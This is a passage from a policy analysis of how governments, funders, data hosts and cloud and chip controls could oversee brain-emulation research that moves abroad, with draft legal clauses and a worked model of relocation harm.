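An employer can forbid its staff to run unreviewed emulations anywhere, including on sabbatical or while advising another company for pay. The contract has to cover unpaid leave too. He Jiankui's university said he had been on unpaid leave since February 2018 and it had known nothing about his experiment. It dismissed him only after the gene-edited twins had been born. Employment terms also don't restrain founders, who set their own, or anyone willing to resign.

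Investors can write similar terms into a financing agreement, though these would not bind a founder who needs no outside money. They can release money in instalments as a company passes each gate, and require it to agree to a review before opening a foreign subsidiary. They can also inspect accounts that a regulator might never see. But investors profit if the company reaches the market sooner, so the backers of an emulation company may want it to avoid review. A pension fund or public development bank, which has a reputation to protect, is more likely to impose these terms than a wealthy enthusiast.

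### Professional guidelines and journals

The ISSCR's guidelines apply to stem cell scientists in any country. They don't override local law, so a scientist in Germany must obey the stricter German rules. In a country with no rules, the guidelines still call for specialised review of sensitive work. Partners in two countries can therefore use them as a common minimum, even if only one country has a law.

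The society cannot inspect a laboratory or fine anyone, so it asks funders to make grant holders follow the guidelines and asks journals to require a statement from authors. This can work well on academics, who need both grants and papers. A company that sells a product may need neither, so it can disregard the society's opinion unless its staff care what the society thinks.

Journals, too, can refuse a paper only after the experiment is over, as with He Jiankui's account of the gene-edited twins, which no journal has published. A refusal may discourage the next team, but only if editors check what authors tell them. They often failed to do so with research on organ transplants in China. Chinese hospitals had used organs from executed prisoners, and professional bodies had called on journals to reject studies based on them. A 2019 study by the Australian ethicist Wendy Rogers and colleagues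 found that more than 90 per cent of 445 papers on transplants in China did not report whether the organs came from prisoners. Several journals later retracted papers.

Brain emulation researchers depend on journals even less. Both virtual flies built from full wiring diagrams in 2026 were first described in preprints, which authors post online before journal review. Preprint servers could require proof of approval too, but anyone can put a paper and its code on a personal website.

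### The private team that publishes nothing

Suppose a wealthy founder pays a dozen people to run a mouse emulation on rented servers abroad, and they publish nothing. The team has no grant to lose, no paper for a journal to refuse and no university overseeing it. Professional guidelines matter only if a member of the team chooses to follow them. A law that binds a country's nationals and residents could apply to some of the team, but the authorities would have to learn that the emulation exists before they could enforce it.

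Funders would most likely learn about an unreviewed emulation from an employee. Many specialists on such a team would hope to work at a university again. Funders could therefore ask every applicant to declare any unreviewed emulation they had worked on, whoever paid for it, and treat a false answer as research misconduct. An engineer who planned to return to academic work would then have a reason to ask the team's founder for proof of approval.

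A person who reports the team also needs somewhere to send the report and protection from being sued for breach of confidence. He Jiankui's foreign advisers had nowhere to send a report. A reporting scheme would still miss a loyal team whose members never planned to leave, and none of the rules discussed here would reliably stop such a team.

### A draft duty on persons

A law for researchers and companies could read:

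> A citizen or resident of this country, or a company registered or managed here, must not run a covered emulation in any country, or knowingly give substantial help to someone who does, unless a recognised reviewer has approved the run. A covered emulation is a computer model, built from measurements of a particular vertebrate or cephalopod, that is intended to reproduce how its whole brain works. Substantial help means directing the run or supplying money, staff, computing or unpublished data for it. Teaching, publishing, visiting a laboratory and giving general technical advice are not substantial help. The government will publish a list of recognised reviewers, including reviewers in other countries.

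The wording does not require double criminality, so it applies whether or not the host country restricts emulation. The definition of help is meant to avoid the uncertainty that kept German scientists out of their partners' laboratories. Recognising foreign reviewers lets a researcher join a properly reviewed project abroad without applying twice. The definition of a covered emulation does not mention connectomes, so a developer could not avoid the rules by building the model from recordings alone.

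The most serious objection is that the duty would mainly restrain people who would have sought review anyway. A careful professor would turn down a foreign project whose approval was unclear, but a secretive founder would go ahead, expecting the host country not to cooperate with investigators. Foreign residents could also escape the duty by leaving. If only one country adopted the law, it might lose a noticeable share of its emulation researchers and protect very few emulations.

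Clearer wording would reduce that drawback but not solve the problem of proof. The duty would probably work best against companies and senior researchers with assets, jobs or reputations at home. It would be much stronger if several countries with large research groups adopted it together, because a specialist who left one would have fewer attractive places to go.

### A draft duty on funders

A government could require public funders to include this term in every grant for brain mapping or emulation, and private foundations could adopt it voluntarily:

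> The recipient, and any organisation it controls, will not run a covered emulation in any country, with money from any source, unless a recognised reviewer has approved the run. The recipient will include this term in every sub-award and in every agreement to share unpublished data from the project. The term lasts for ten years after the final payment. A recipient that breaks it must repay the award and may not apply for another for five years.

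The phrase "money from any source" prevents a laboratory from mapping a brain with public money and then asking a donor to pay for running the emulation without review. The ten-year term matters because a team might finish a scan long before anyone could emulate the animal.

The main objection is that a developer can refuse the money, just as American laboratories derived stem cell lines with private funds. A university might also turn down a small grant that would restrict the whole institution for ten years, and the project would then go to a private funder with no conditions.

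The term is therefore most useful when the funder pays for something the recipient could not easily get elsewhere, such as a complete scan of a mouse brain. A funder that waited until the brain map was public would have much less to offer.

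## Rules that follow brain data and computing

A team that takes no grants and publishes nothing still needs a brain map and computers to run the emulation. A rule on either could affect the team through its suppliers, wherever its members live. But maps of fly brains are already public, and computers that could emulate a fly or mouse brain are too common to single out. The best target for a rule is probably a complete map of a mammal's brain, which nobody has made yet.

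### How laboratories release brain maps

Neuroscientists usually share their brain maps freely. FlyWire, the Princeton-based project that mapped a female fly's brain, offers its published data under a Creative Commons licence that lets anyone copy and adapt them for non-commercial purposes, with credit. It built the map from microscope images that another team had released on the same terms. Anyone can download the connections from Zenodo, a public repository, as *FlyWire Whole-brain Connectome Connectivity Data* (2024). A second map, which adds the nerve cord, is also free online, according to FlyWire's *The BANC*.

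FlyWire has stricter rules for unpublished data. Researchers in fly laboratories apply for access, and they must get the agreement of the laboratories that identified an unpublished neuron before presenting it. These conditions protect scientists' credit for their work, and they suggest that neuroscientists will accept limits on access when they agree with the reason.

The licence does not stop anyone from running the published map as an emulation. Its ban on commercial use might deter a start-up, but the licence depends mainly on copyright, and American copyright law does not protect facts such as which neuron connects to which. Creative Commons licences are also irrevocable, so FlyWire could attach a new condition to its next map but not to the copies of this one that people already have.

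### How controlled-access databases work

Genetic databases are much more restrictive, because a genome can identify the person it came from. To use one of NIH's controlled-access databases, a scientist submits an application that describes the project and names the people who will work on it, and an official at the scientist's institution signs it. A committee checks that the purpose fits what the donors agreed to. Approval normally lasts a year, and the scientist must report on the work to renew it. The National Cancer Institute's *Important Reminders About the Use of AI and Protecting Human Genomic Data* says that users may share the data, or anything derived from them, only with people or organisations named in the application.

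NIH can investigate a breach and withdraw access, but it depends heavily on institutions to report their own mistakes. Some database operators avoid this weakness by keeping the data on their own computers. Researchers log in, run their analysis there and take away only the results. The operator can record what each user does, which makes an audit far easier than searching a university's hard drives.

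NIH also restricts AI models trained on controlled data. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) barred users from sharing generative models trained on the data, or the models' parameters. Scientists need NIH's approval to train such a model, according to WashU's *NIH Guidance on Genomic Data and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In a request for public comments, NIH explained that a model can memorise the underlying data and leak them, and that for now users may not keep these models after a project closes. This is a useful precedent for emulation because the restrictions cover models built from the data as well as the data themselves.

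The NIH system would not cover a mouse connectome. NIH's draft policy on controlled access, published in December 2025, excludes research that produces only non-human data (NIH, 2025). The policy aims to protect donors' privacy, which is not an issue for a mouse. An emulation rule could use the same controlled-access procedure but would need to justify it by the welfare of the emulated animal.

### A provenance rule for brain data

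The American and German cut-off dates for stem cell lines were provenance rules, and the NIH registry of approved lines is another. A provenance rule for emulation would let a developer run a brain map only if the map came from a registered scan and the developer accepted the conditions attached to it.

The scanning facility should register a scan before imaging starts. It would record the species, the source of the brain, how much of the brain it planned to image and at what resolution, and who had approved the work on the living animal. After reconstruction it would add a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file. Anyone can recalculate the hash to confirm that a file is the registered one. But changing even one character of the file changes the hash, so the hash cannot link an altered copy to the original.

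The facility should not certify its own scan, because the developer is its customer. The body that approved the animal research would confirm directly to the registry that the approval was real and covered this brain. He Jiankui's clinic never checked with the ethics committee named on his forged certificate. For a human brain, the certifier would also need the donor's specific consent to emulation, because someone who left their brain to science in 2010 probably did not expect anyone to run a copy of it.

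Most uses of the map would need no further approval. Scientists could browse it, count cell types, compare it with other maps or simulate a single circuit. They would need new approval to run a large part of the brain as a working network, which would set the number of copies and the amount of simulated time. They would have to apply again to make more copies or to connect the network to a body with a sense of pain.

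The rule has to define how much of a brain counts as a large part. A rule that applied only to complete brains would repeat the ISSCR's mistake with embryo models, because a developer could avoid it by leaving out one region. A limit of, say, a tenth of the brain's neurons would be arbitrary, but so is the 14-day limit on embryo research, and a reviewer could check compliance with either. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that scientists have already mapped contains well under 1 per cent of the animal's neurons, so work on it would remain unrestricted.

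Derived models are the hardest part. A modeller might simplify the map, fit it to recordings and save the result in a format that looks nothing like the original. The conditions should therefore depend on what a file makes possible. A term in the data agreement could read:

> The user will not run a model of more than a tenth of the neurons in this brain, or give anyone else the means to do so, unless a recognised reviewer has approved the run. This term covers the map and anything that could be used to rebuild that much of the network, including connection lists, fitted models and saved states of a running model. It does not cover published statistics or models of smaller circuits. The user will share covered material only with people who have accepted this term.

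Reviewers would still face borderline cases, such as an ordinary neural network trained to copy an emulation's outputs. The copy would be a simulation under the definition used by Zanichelli and colleagues, since it need not share the brain's internal workings, but a reviewer might struggle to tell how much of those workings it had reproduced. Similar questions remain unsettled in genetics. AMIA, an American association for medical informatics, has asked NIH to specify who governs datasets that researchers derive from controlled data or link to them.

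A data agreement binds only the people who sign it. If an employee leaked a mouse brain map, the host could sue the employee but would probably have no contract with anyone who downloaded it. A provenance rule therefore also needs a law, or at least funders and journals that refuse work without a registration number.

### Maps that are already public

Regulators cannot use a provenance rule to recall a public brain map, because nobody knows who has copies. A government could require FlyWire to take its files down, but this would mainly inconvenience honest people who do not already have them.

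A law can still restrict the use of old data. NIH is less strict in its draft policy for human data, asking institutions to assess the risk of data they have already shared but not requiring them to put those data behind controls. If an emulation rule exempted everything released before a certain date, laboratories would have a reason to publish a mouse brain map just before that date. A rule on running emulations should therefore apply from its start date to all maps, including those released earlier.

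This hardly matters for flies, since few proposals would protect an emulated insect. The rule's value depends on whether it takes effect before someone publishes a complete map of a vertebrate brain. It also gives little protection against a laboratory that scans its own mouse in a country without the rule. The German cut-off date had a similar weakness. But very few facilities can scan a whole brain, so an agreement among the countries that host them would cover most of the supply of scans for some years.

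### Identifying cloud customers

Developers who have a brain map also need computers, and many would rent them. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers. The companies would collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and login IP addresses, identify anyone who owned at least a quarter of a customer company, and keep the records for two years after the account closed. Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have the same duties. A separate section would require reports on the training of large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

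The proposal would have applied to American cloud companies' data centres abroad, so moving to an American-owned server in Singapore would not have avoided it. But it exempted accounts held and owned entirely by Americans, and a developer could have rented from a non-American company.

The Commerce Department has not adopted the proposal, which lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked the 2023 executive order on AI that had called for the reports. i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, had objected that the proposal had no "coherent and rational scope" and ignored which companies have access to information about customers. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) thought good cybersecurity practice would work better than identity checks. That may be true of hacking, but better security at a cloud company would not reveal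 an unreviewed emulation.

Even if the rule had taken effect, it probably would not have required reports on emulations. The proposal defined training as any process by which an AI model learns from data, which could include fitting an emulation to recordings. But it required reports only for models with the features of a large general-purpose system, such as tens of billions of parameters and training on broad data, or other features the department would specify. Running a finished model did not count as training.

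### The American rule on remote access

The United States has gone much further in controlling advanced chips. For years its export rules restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official advice that providing computing capacity was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no hardware, software or technology.

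The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control agency, changed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions. Suppliers need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide if they know the centre will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the limit also applies to several data centres linked together, so an operator cannot avoid it by dividing the work between buildings.

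The obligation continues after the chips are sold. If a data centre in Malaysia starts serving a restricted customer years later, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that suppliers should keep records of a foreign data centre's checks on its customers. If the centre will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before going ahead.

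The rule's legal basis is disputed. BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, that would give it power over this kind of service. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026), but it had not become law when BIS issued the rule. A court could decide that BIS exceeded its authority.

This is still the closest existing model for a rule that follows computing across borders, but it would not stop an American or European developer from running an emulation in Singapore. Whether it applies depends on where the customer has its headquarters. The customer's use of the computing matters only for one exception, which covers computing used solely to recommend commercial products, services or content, if the supplier reports the arrangement. A separate part of the rule requires licences for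 advanced chips sent to Singapore and several other countries, but it exempts recipients with American headquarters and sets no conditions on how they use the chips. Congress wrote the underlying law for national security and foreign policy, so the welfare of an emulated mouse would be a strained reason to extend it.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the same rule removed an export control on the weights of AI models, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. The agency had announced in 2025 that it would not enforce that control. The control applied only to the largest AI systems, so it would not have stopped anyone from exporting a file containing a fitted model of a mouse brain.

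### Tracking chips

Congress has also been considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require chipmakers to have a way to verify the location of advanced chips sent abroad. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) lists the methods the bill allows: inspections, sworn statements from companies, or a signal that the chip sends when it connects to a network. An American research centre concluded in September 2026 that the signal would be the cheapest.

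An industry group that includes Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, had called the requirements untested and possibly unworkable. Nvidia then announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to use its own tracking software. In early December congressional leaders agreed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. A related measure in the same package would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Congress had not yet passed the package.

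Location tracking can show an emulation regulator that a chip is in Dubai, but not whether it is running a mouse brain emulation or a translation service. It also cannot switch the chip off. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, plans a stricter proposal that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Such a system could in principle enforce a ban on a particular developer, but someone would first have to find out what that developer was doing.

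### Would a computing threshold catch an emulation?

Several AI laws apply only above a certain amount of computing, on the theory that larger AI systems are more dangerous. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations in total. The BIS limit instead applies to how much computing a customer can use at once.

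BIS sets its limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a score that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. In a separate rule from January 2026, BIS placed Nvidia's H200 in a class of chips that score less than 21,000 each. Exceeding the limit therefore takes more than 570 chips of that class, though fewer of a newer type.

The table compares both thresholds with published estimates for emulations running at the speed of a real brain. The mouse range combines the two editions of the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues. The speed for the human emulation comes from the web edition, and the chip counts come from Asimov Press and Zanichelli and colleagues. For the fly, the table uses the top speed of one modern GPU, about 10¹⁵ calculations a second, which is probably more than a fly emulation needs.

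| | Fruit fly | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations a second | Up to 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10¹³ to 10¹⁶ | About 10¹⁹ |
| Running time to reach 10²⁵ calculations | Over 300 years | 32 to 16,000 years | 12 days |
| GPUs for a simple model | 1 | About 20 | About 20,000 |
| Above the BIS limit of roughly 570 chips? | No | No | Yes |

The European threshold covers training, so running an emulation does not count toward it. Even if the threshold were extended to running, a developer could run an emulated mouse for its whole natural life of two or three years and stay far below it.

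Fitting a model to recordings could take more computing than running it. Zanichelli and colleagues note that fitting can be intensive but leave it out of their estimates. At the highest estimate for a mouse, fitting would have to simulate about 32 years of brain activity to reach 10²⁵ calculations. A developer with a large cluster might do that by running thousands of short trials in parallel. This computing would count towards a training threshold, but a fitted mouse brain would probably not be a general-purpose AI model, so the European presumption still would not apply.

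The human figures are far less certain than they appear in the table. Depending on which estimate in the 2008 roadmap is used, 10²⁵ calculations would run an emulated person for anywhere from a hundred-thousandth of a second (the highest estimate of the computing needed) to about 300 years (the lowest).

Running an emulation more slowly would reduce the number of chips it needs at any one time, but not the number of calculations in each simulated second. A limit on total calculations would therefore still apply to a slow run, while a limit on chips might not. Memory needs would make a chip limit somewhat harder to avoid with a human emulation, which would require one to three petabytes and fill the memory of at least 3,500 of today's largest GPUs even if it ran very slowly.

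A government could lower the limit to 20 chips to cover mouse emulations, but it would then collect reports from universities, film studios, banks and thousands of ordinary software companies. Most animal emulations use too little computing for a threshold to separate them from other work.

### The EU AI Act and a run abroad

The EU AI Act applies to any company that sells an AI system in the EU, wherever the company is based, and to organisations located in the EU that use one. It also applies to foreign providers and users if the system's output is used in the EU. According to the preamble, this last rule is meant partly to prevent circumvention, such as when a European company hires a foreign one to run the system.

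Suppose a Dutch university runs an emulated mouse on rented servers in Singapore. The run would probably fall within the territorial scope of the EU's AI Act because the university is in the EU. But the Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also exempts research, testing and development done before a system goes on the market. The university would therefore have no duties under the Act.

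A company in Singapore that tested drugs on an emulated mouse for a German manufacturer would have a weaker claim to the exemptions, because it would be providing a commercial service whose output is used in the EU. Lawyers could still dispute whether the emulation was an AI system, because the Act's definition requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate outputs, and a network copied directly from a wiring diagram might not do that.

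Even if the EU AI Act clearly covered brain emulations, it would do little to protect them. The Act protects people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and its duties concern matters such as biased decisions and dangerous products. None of them requires anyone to ask whether the system itself might suffer. The Act is more useful as a drafting model. A European emulation law could copy its rule on outputs to cover foreign companies that sell results to European customers, but would have to leave out its research exemption.

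### What these controls would cost

Restricting data slows science. Muñoz Arias was able to rebuild the virtual fly by Minnick and colleagues and challenge their interpretation because the map was public. With controlled access, a critic would have to explain the project to a committee, perhaps one that included the original authors' colleagues, and wait for approval. Students at poorer universities would lose most, since their institutions have fewer staff to handle applications. A rule can reduce these problems by keeping data on worms, flies and small pieces of larger brains open and by giving the committee a deadline. It would still slow some research, which would be hard to justify if emulated mice turned out to feel nothing.

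Identity checks on cloud customers affect people who have nothing to do with emulation. These checks reveal little new when the provider already knows who pays the bill, but inspecting what customers run would expose medical records, trade secrets and private messages. Lennart Heim and colleagues, in a 2024 paper on cloud providers' role in AI regulation, argue that providers can estimate a customer's computing use from information they already collect, which would be much less intrusive than reading the customer's files. These estimates could identify a possible human emulation, but they couldn't distinguish a mouse emulation from other small computing jobs.

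A less intrusive alternative is for cloud contracts, which already forbid various uses, to forbid unreviewed emulation as well. The provider would not have to inspect anything, but it could close an account after a credible report from an employee or a regulator. A dishonest customer would ignore the clause until someone reported them.

These controls also give a few organisations more power. The host of the only complete mouse map could favour its own researchers, and a handful of cloud companies could refuse projects they considered too much trouble. An independent access committee that published its reasons and allowed appeals would limit the host's favouritism. The power of a government that controls most of the world's advanced chips would be harder to limit. American policy on these chips has changed repeatedly. The government published a worldwide licensing system in January 2025,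 announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the system, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026. A brain emulation rule that depended on chip controls could lapse if a trade deal removed them.

### Which control to use at which stage

Registration is worth introducing now for vertebrate brains, because it involves few scanning facilities and takes each one a few hours of paperwork. Funders could make it a condition of their grants without waiting for a law. If emulated animals turn out not to matter morally, the registry will still help scientists keep track of their data.

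Controlled access becomes worthwhile when a project is about to complete a map of a whole mammal's brain. The best arrangement is probably a shared platform that holds the map on its own computers and lets scientists analyse it there. The platform could also run approved emulations and keep the record of simulated time, which a developer would otherwise control. It would have to open before the map is finished, because a single public release of the map would end control over access.

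To oversee the running of mouse emulations, a regulator should rely on the data agreement and the duty on researchers and companies, without using computing thresholds. A human emulation, by contrast, would need thousands of chips, so a duty on large data centres to ask customers using that many whether they are running one would affect relatively few businesses. That duty is not urgent while no complete map of a human brain exists, and a government that writes it too early would have to guess how much computing a human emulation will need.

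## Setting a gate's strictness and testing it against relocation

Rules on people, money and data would cover many of the emulation projects that leave a country, but not all. This leaves a serious objection to strict review. A demanding gate could send work to places where people take less care, and so cause more total harm than no gate. Whether that happens depends on how many projects leave and how much worse they become.

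### The break-even share

Suppose a country has N emulation projects. Without a gate, each causes harm of h0 on average, so the total is N × h0. The country then sets a gate, and a share d of the projects leaves. The projects that stay cause average harm of hg, counting abandoned ones as zero, and those that leave cause ha. Total harm is now:

N × [(1 − d) × hg + d × ha]

The gate lowers total harm if the part in square brackets is less than h0. Multiplying it out gives hg + d × (ha − hg) < h0. If ha exceeds h0, and h0 exceeds hg, then ha − hg is positive and dividing by it gives the break-even share:

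d < (h0 − hg) / (ha − hg)

In an example with invented numbers, each of 20 projects causes 10 units of harm without a gate, 4 if it stays under the gate and 16 if it leaves. The break-even share of projects leaving is (10 − 4) / (16 − 4), or one half.

| Share that leaves | Harm at home | Harm abroad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| 0.2 | 64 | 64 | 128 |
| 0.5 | 40 | 160 | 200 |
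| 0.6 | 32 | 192 | 224 |

The break-even share of projects leaving is the cut in harm from review divided by the sum of that cut and the rise in harm from leaving. The units of harm cancel out, so the calculation works even though nobody can measure the suffering of an emulation. In this example, review cuts a project's harm by 60 per cent and leaving raises it by 60 per cent, so the break-even share is one half, as it would be for any pair of equal percentages. If leaving tripled the harm instead, the break-even share would fall to about 23 per cent.

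Climate economists have a similar measure for factories that move to avoid emissions rules. *Carbon Tariff* gives the usual definition of the leakage rate, which is the increase in emissions abroad divided by the reduction at home. A rate above 100 per cent means the rule has made things worse overall. In the invented example, the rate is 47 per cent when a fifth of the projects leave and 114 per cent when three fifths do.

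Estimates of carbon leakage have varied widely. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) cited one range of 6 to 17 per cent and another, from a 2005 model by Babiker, of 25 to 130 per cent, but added that real-world conditions made the worst outcomes unlikely. Babiker's figures were higher partly because he assumed that buyers do not care where a product was made. That assumption would often hold for emulation, since a drug company can use results from a foreign server as easily as those from a local one.

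No study has measured d for embryo research. The American funding limits drove few scientists abroad, but moving a computer file is much easier than moving a laboratory, so the share that relocates could be far higher for running an emulation.

### Does leaving make a project worse?

If relocated work is no worse than ungated work, the gate cannot raise total harm. Average harm under the gate is a weighted average of hg and ha. If neither exceeds h0, their average cannot exceed it, whatever share of projects leaves. In the worst case, every project leaves and causes as much harm as before, so the gate does not reduce harm.

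Critics could overlook this if the most harmful projects are also the most likely to leave. Suppose 4 of the 20 projects would cause 16 units of harm each wherever they ran, while the other 16 would cause 8.5 each without a gate. The four leave, and review cuts the harm from each of the rest to 4 units. Total harm falls from 200 to 128. The projects abroad average 16 units, well above the old overall average of 10, but they would have caused the same harm at home. To show that a gate backfires, a critic has to compare each relocated project with what the same team would have done at home.

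A university team that moves to a private company abroad leaves behind colleagues who might object, an ethics office and perhaps a student newspaper, and it may become more secretive. But the software is the same in both countries, and a secretive private team probably had few of these checks to lose. Relocation therefore seems likely to worsen academic projects more than private ones, although academics are also less likely to move.

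### Choosing how strict to be

A gate can pass the break-even test and still be too strict. Suppose a moderate gate limits how many copies a team may run and for how much simulated time. It reduces harm to 5 units per remaining project, and 2 of the 20 projects leave. A stricter gate also requires strong evidence that the emulation cannot suffer. It reduces harm to 2 units per remaining project, but 8 projects leave. If each project that leaves still causes 16 units of harm abroad, total harm is 122 units under the moderate gate and 152 under the strict one.

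Both gates do better than having no gate, which results in 200 units. Under the strict gate, 40 per cent of projects relocate, which is below its break-even share of 57 per cent, so a regulator who looked only at this comparison would approve it. But the strict gate would do better than the moderate gate only if five or fewer projects relocated.

A regulator won't have such exact figures, but it can still judge each requirement by how much protection it adds and how many teams it is likely to drive away. A limit on copies prevents a lot of possible suffering and barely restricts most researchers. No laboratory can yet supply strong evidence that an emulation cannot suffer, so requiring such evidence amounts to a ban. A government may decide that a ban is right, but it should then expect teams to relocate.

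Regulators can also be stricter at the stages that are hardest to move. A team that needs one of the few suitable sets of microscopes will accept more conditions than a team that already has the finished map. Reviewers should therefore settle the conditions for running a mouse emulation before the scan, and keep the later approval quick.

### What the model leaves out

In the model, an abandoned project counts as a success because it causes no harm. But the project might have led to a treatment for epilepsy, or replaced experiments on thousands of living mice. If emulations feel nothing, those lost benefits are the gate's main effect. A regulator who counted them would choose a somewhat looser gate than the model implies.

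The model also describes only a single moment. The American stem cell limits mostly delayed research, so an early count of lost projects would have exaggerated their lasting effect. An early count could instead understate the effect of limits on emulation. Few projects can relocate while scanning depends on rare machines, but many more could once a mouse map is public, so a gate that passes the test in 2028 might fail it in 2035.

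A gate may also influence other governments. Many countries adopted the 14-day limit without any treaty, and if an emulation rule spread the same way, harm abroad would fall. Other governments might instead see an opening, as some scientists in China, India and Brazil did when the United States held back from embryo research. New foreign projects would then add harm that would not show up in a count of departures.

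### How organoid researchers handle differing national rules

Researchers who grow neural organoids have already had to think about oversight that stops at the border. Neural organoids are clusters of human brain cells, usually a few millimetres across, grown from stem cells. The largest contain one to two million neurons, about as many as a bee's brain. Most experts doubt that today's organoids can feel anything, but there is no accepted test that could settle the question.

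In November 2025, scientists, ethicists, lawyers, patient advocates and journalists met at the Asilomar Conference in California to discuss oversight of human neural organoid and assembloid research. The conference report, *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research*, says that hundreds of laboratories work under national rules and that no international body oversees the whole field. One working group said nobody knew how much organoid research was under way.

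The participants favoured shared authority, with common ethical boundaries and room for regional differences, over a single world regulator. Their main example was research on monkeys and other primates, which some regions treat as a national priority while others are banning it. One group proposed an international body that would advise local review committees and set baseline standards for them to adapt. Most groups preferred guidance to binding law and hoped that journals and funders would make researchers follow the guidance.

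This is a sensible way to begin when people disagree about basic values, but the participants left the hardest questions open: whether to create a new organisation, how to enforce its guidance, and what should happen when two regions reach different conclusions. The Asilomar Conference report recommends spending two to three years on draft guidelines, a monitoring system and a design for a permanent organisation. It does not discuss researchers moving abroad to avoid review or propose that countries recognise one another's approvals.

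The usual assumptions about which countries are strict are also unreliable. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Neural organoids* (2026) found that the only guidelines written specifically for organoids were those issued by China's national ethics committee in April 2025. They call for specialised review committees and several methods of checking neural organoids for signs of consciousness. Britain had no guidance specific to neural organoids.

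### Fast decisions and clear criteria

Reviewing applications quickly is the easiest way to keep projects from moving abroad. Kawasaki took its stem cell trial to Thailand because it considered Japanese regulation too slow, and the Asilomar groups listed excessive bureaucracy among the most likely ways for oversight to fail. A two-month deadline would suit most emulation projects, since a mouse scan takes years and the team can apply while the scan is still running. If the deadline passes without a decision, the application should go to a second panel. Automatic approval would be faster, but it would reward teams for submitting applications too complicated to read in time.

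Clear criteria also help because a team can judge whether it has a chance before it applies. The National Academies' *The Emerging Field of Human Neural Organoids, Transplants, and Chimeras* (2021) describes three tiers of research. The lowest can go ahead under existing rules, the middle needs extra review, and the top should not happen for now. Britain uses a version of this system for animals that contain human cells and sends the middle tier to a national expert committee.

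An emulation gate could have a lowest tier for emulations of worms, flies and small circuits. Emulating more than a tenth of a vertebrate's brain would need review. The top tier might contain emulations of people who never consented, and mammal emulations connected to a body with a sense of pain. Most current work would then need no new approval.

The boundaries between tiers need numbers. The British guidance requires national review if an experiment might make an animal's brain function in a more "human-like" way, but the Nuffield Council on Bioethics points out that the guidance never defines this term. China's organoid guidelines set no limit on the proportion of human cells in an animal. Two careful committees could read such rules differently, and a developer who could choose between them would pick the more lenient one. Numerical limits have a drawback too, because developers can design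 projects to fall just below them.

More teams stay when a gate is fast and clear, but speed and clarity don't restrict the teams that still leave or prevent any harm they cause abroad.

### A common minimum

Relocated projects do less harm if the countries that receive them also have rules, even if those rules differ from the home country's. In the example where three fifths of projects leave, if a common minimum reduces the harm of each relocated project from 16 units to 12, total harm falls from 224 to 176. The break-even share rises from one half to three quarters, so the gate now does more good than harm, even though three fifths of projects still leave.

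The minimum requirements could be few. Before a run starts, someone in the host country would confirm the approval with the reviewer who issued it. The team would accept a limit on copies and simulated time, and keep a log that an inspector could read. Each country could add stricter rules.

For a mouse emulation, the agreement should focus on scanning, because only a handful of sites have enough fast electron microscopes, while thousands of companies have enough chips to run the emulation. For a human emulation, the countries with the largest data centres would matter as well. The United States and China would probably both have to join, since each has strong research groups in the field and a lot of computing power.

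A treaty may not be necessary. AAALAC International, a non-profit, inspects animal laboratories that volunteer for accreditation. By 2021 it had accredited facilities in 49 countries, according to the National Academies. Its standards protect octopuses and other cephalopods, which American law does not require, so laboratories sometimes accept stricter rules than their own country's. But laboratories that don't want to be inspected don't apply, and an accreditation scheme for emulation would have the same gap.

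Suppliers can also set a minimum standard on their own. The Nuffield Council heard concerns that British tissue banks might receive requests from countries with lower or unknown animal welfare standards and feel unable to refuse. It recommends that the banks turn down any foreign project that British law or accepted British ethical standards would not allow. The host of a mouse brain map could adopt the same policy, provided it did so before releasing the map.

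A country that stays outside any such agreement can weaken it by attracting the business. World Commerce Review's *Carbon leakage and international cooperation* suggests "climate clubs", groups of countries that share rules on emissions, as one way to reduce the incentive to move production abroad. Emulation would be harder in one respect, because a warmer climate harms every country and so gives each some reason to help, while an emulation's suffering would not harm the country hosting it. Members would therefore have to offer something in return for joining, such as access to brain maps and scanning time that they withhold from non-members.

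### Recognising one another's approvals

A team that works in three countries may have to apply for approval three times. Under mutual recognition, one approval would count in all three, which would remove a legitimate reason for the team to move all its work to the country with the least paperwork.

Recognition also creates a new kind of jurisdiction shopping, because the team can apply to the most lenient reviewer on the list. Whether recognition reduces total harm depends on how lenient that reviewer is. Suppose that without recognition, 8 of the 20 projects leave, the 12 that stay cause 4 units of harm each, and relocated projects still cause 16 each, for a total of 176. With recognition, four of the eight stay, but looser review raises average harm at home to 5, so the total is 144. If the most lenient reviewer approved nearly everything and average harm at home rose to 8, the total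 would be 192, which is worse than without recognition.

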